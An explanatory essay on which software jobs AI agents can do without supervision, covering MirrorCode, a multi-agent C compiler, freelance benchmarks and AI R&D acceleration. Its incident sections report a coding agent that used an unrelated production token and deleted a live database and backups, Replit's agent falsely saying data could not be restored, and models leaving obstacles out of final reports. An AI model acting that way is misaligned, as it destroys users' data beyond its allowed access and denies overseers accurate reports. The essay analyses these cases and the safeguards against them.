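| Job | Goal fully stated? | Quick to check? | Unwritten knowledge | Can somebody undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the billing program in another language, with identical output | Yes, the old program defines it | Yes, by comparing outputs | Very little | Yes |
| Design a clearer invoice | Partly | Only by asking people | Some | Until customers receive it |
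| Round only the invoice total | Partly | The code is, its effect on customers isn't | A lot | The code, but not invoices already sent |
| Move all invoices to a new database | Mostly | No | Some | Only with a separate backup |

A quick check can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent gets a job right 30% of the time and a test can identify correct results. If the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real gain is smaller because agents tend to fail the same task repeatedly, but a failed attempt uses only computing time.

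Even a careful agent is risky when its mistakes can't be undone, because trying again doesn't recover lost data. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally destroying something at each dangerous step, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once over 200 such steps (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

This is a way of sorting examples, not a tested theory. The properties also overlap, since a result is hard to check against a goal nobody has fully stated.

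### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

Agents do very well when an existing program defines the goal. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild 25 programs without seeing their source code. The programs include command-line utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original. Some tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers, and it has no internet access.

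Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, but MirrorCode allows far more. On one of its largest tasks, a single run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so the task still counts as unsolved.

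Two weeks is about 80 working hours, roughly three times the longest time horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026. One near-perfect result doesn't establish a 50% success rate, but agents have also done better on other large projects than their time horizons would have suggested. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by someone at METR, describes agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to another system, with imperfect results. METR has offered two possible reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks: the goal is precise and checkable, and AI companies may already train models on similar work.

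The models have probably also seen the original programs in training, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. So memorisation may have helped, but it can't account for most of the results.

MirrorCode is not fully solved. The current leaderboard includes only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each one in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. They get three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt.

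Copying a program's behaviour exactly also requires very little unwritten knowledge. An agent that rewrote the billing program with identical output would keep the totals on old invoices unchanged and the wholesaler's program working, even if it had no information about either, because the old program already meets both requirements. It would need that information only if somebody asked it to change the program's behaviour.

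### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Writing a C compiler is a similar job, since a compiler's correct behaviour is already defined. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes an early 2026 experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session for the next task. No agent was in charge. Most picked the next obvious problem, though Carlini gave a few agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code.

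The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working version of Linux for three processor families. It also passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent with an imperfect test "will solve the wrong problem". He also had to step in when the agents got stuck. Building Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same fault, fixing it and overwriting each other's work. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to build the rest. If Linux then ran, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had built. If it didn't run, the agents could narrow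 the search by having GCC build more of those files. This let each agent work on a different fault.

Near the end, the agents began to break existing features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini set up a system that tested every change and enforced the results more strictly. That helped, but when he later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still often broke existing features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

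The agents never managed to make the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors small enough. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, and theirs came to more than 60, so their compiler hands that step to GCC. The agents' compiler also produces slower programs than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off.

Carlini rates the code as reasonable but far below an expert's. Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, was more impressed. In a review excerpted by Willison, he compares it to a competent textbook implementation. He also thinks AI is automating the writing of code, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

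Opus 4.6 is now several generations old. EvoX Genesis has since produced a larger C compiler at a small fraction of the cost, but its reported tests did not include building Linux.

### Freelance projects

Most paid work comes with neither an exact reference nor an automatic test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such work by giving them freelance projects that clients paid professionals to complete. The projects go well beyond programming, to fields such as architecture and video. People compare the agent's result with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

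The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

If only 41.3% of an agent's results are at least as good as a professional's, a client still has to check every one. Using the agent can still be worthwhile when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as with a drawing or a short video. It saves less time when the reviewer has to reconstruct the work to find the mistakes, as with a long financial model. A bad result does little lasting damage if the client rejects it before using it.

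Freelance projects also depend less on hidden context than a permanent job does. The client is hiring a stranger, so the brief has to contain most of what the stranger needs. Jobs that depend too much on the company's habits to explain in a brief usually go to employees instead. The billing company could hire a freelancer to design a new invoice, but a freelancer hired to change the rounding would probably miss the wholesaler, just as the agent did. A score of 41.3% on work meant for outsiders may therefore overstate how much of an employee's work the same agent could do.

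### Work that depends on judgement

For some work, nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good. METR's November 2026 update included two such tasks, according to Newsroom America, which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review.

In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

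The two results may have different causes. METR's staff know which tests already exist, which ones failed and what they hope to learn next. A model without this knowledge could propose a sensible test that METR has no use for, and a capable newcomer might do the same. The philosophy task is better evidence of poor judgement, because an argument contains most of what a reader needs to assess it. But two tasks are a small sample of what people call judgement, and philosophy is very different from deciding how to organise a billing program.

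One explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer can score a mathematical answer or check whether a program passes its tests. But a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

Software projects contain many decisions like this. An agent's session may end long before anyone can tell whether a design will suit next year's requests or whether a feature is worth maintaining. The agent can still draft several options for a maintainer to choose from, but then it isn't working alone.

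### How an agent deleted a live database

Programmers can usually undo a bad change to code, because the repository holds every earlier version. But databases and other live systems change all the time, and a deleted record is gone unless somebody has kept a copy.

In late April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of car rental software company PocketOS, was using Cursor with an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), Crane gave the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. The agent ran into a credential, or login detail, that didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem without stopping to ask, and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file.

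The agent used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups that Railway stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, but a full reconstruction was still expected to take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

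Most of these details come from Crane, who blamed both Cursor and Railway and had reason to play down his own part, but the course of events is fairly clear. Since its task was in the staging environment, the agent presumably didn't know that its command would delete live data or the backups. Somebody at PocketOS may have known what the token could do, but the agent couldn't have learned that from the token itself. The agent guessed at this project context instead of asking for it.

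More context might not have been enough, though. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had violated. If those rules were in its context window when it acted, it failed to apply them. The "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted that way, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

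The agent's permissions are easier to judge. Its task was in staging, but it had production-level access to Railway, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would have given Crane a chance to stop it. If both safeguards had failed, he could still have restored the data from a backup in a separate account that the token couldn't reach.

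None of these safeguards depends on the agent understanding the project. A company may never be able to write down everything its staff know about its live systems, but it can decide which of those systems an agent can change.

Replit, which sells a coding agent, reached a similar conclusion after its agent deleted data from user Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, when it was supposed to be working on development. According to Fortune (2025), the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring earlier versions, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. These changes limit the damage the agent can do or make it easier to repair.

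Replit's agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone depends on its final report. Even if every statement in the report is true, it can mislead by leaving out that a file was missing or that the agent had to skip a step.

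OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other tests of this kind. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

Suppose an agent is moving the billing company's invoices and can't open the password-protected archive for 2019. If it says so, somebody can find the password the same afternoon. If it reports only that the move is complete, the company may not discover the gap until a tax inspector asks for an invoice, and by then the company may have deleted the old database, making the loss permanent. Counting the invoices before and after the move would reveal the gap whatever the agent reported.

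### Agents inside AI companies

The experience of companies that develop these models seems to contradict much of this. Claude Code writes most of Anthropic's new code, even though the codebase is private and presumably has many unwritten rules. If missing context were a severe problem, agents should struggle there too.

AI also appears to be speeding up the work itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark results, computing power and staff numbers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

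The main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but stresses how uncertain this is. Taken literally, this means the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one, since four fifths of the extra 0.9 would disappear.

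Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

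These findings show that agents are useful beyond toy problems, but not that they work alone. The share of code an agent writes doesn't show who decided what to build, explained the constraints or rejected early versions. Benchmark scores measure improvement on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a fixed goal and a result that anyone could time, and a person was still directing the work, so the experiment measures what people and models achieve together.

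In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Much of the context in such work goes into these decisions. For example, a researcher who asks an agent to run a particular experiment has already used what they know about earlier failures to choose it.

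People may be supplying less of this than they used to. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, so each agent must be getting less of their attention than a single one would. AI companies can also adapt their work to agents more readily than most companies can, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did.

How well agents work alone depends heavily on the kind of job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they monitor a model while it learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Missing context is a plausible reason for the difference, because a check usually answers a narrow question and leaves the system unchanged, while a code change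 has to fit a large existing system. The coding tasks may also simply be harder.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test at Epoch AI. The companies' own figures are compatible with that answer. They measure how much agents produce and how fast the models improve, but not how often a researcher had to tell an agent something it couldn't have looked up.
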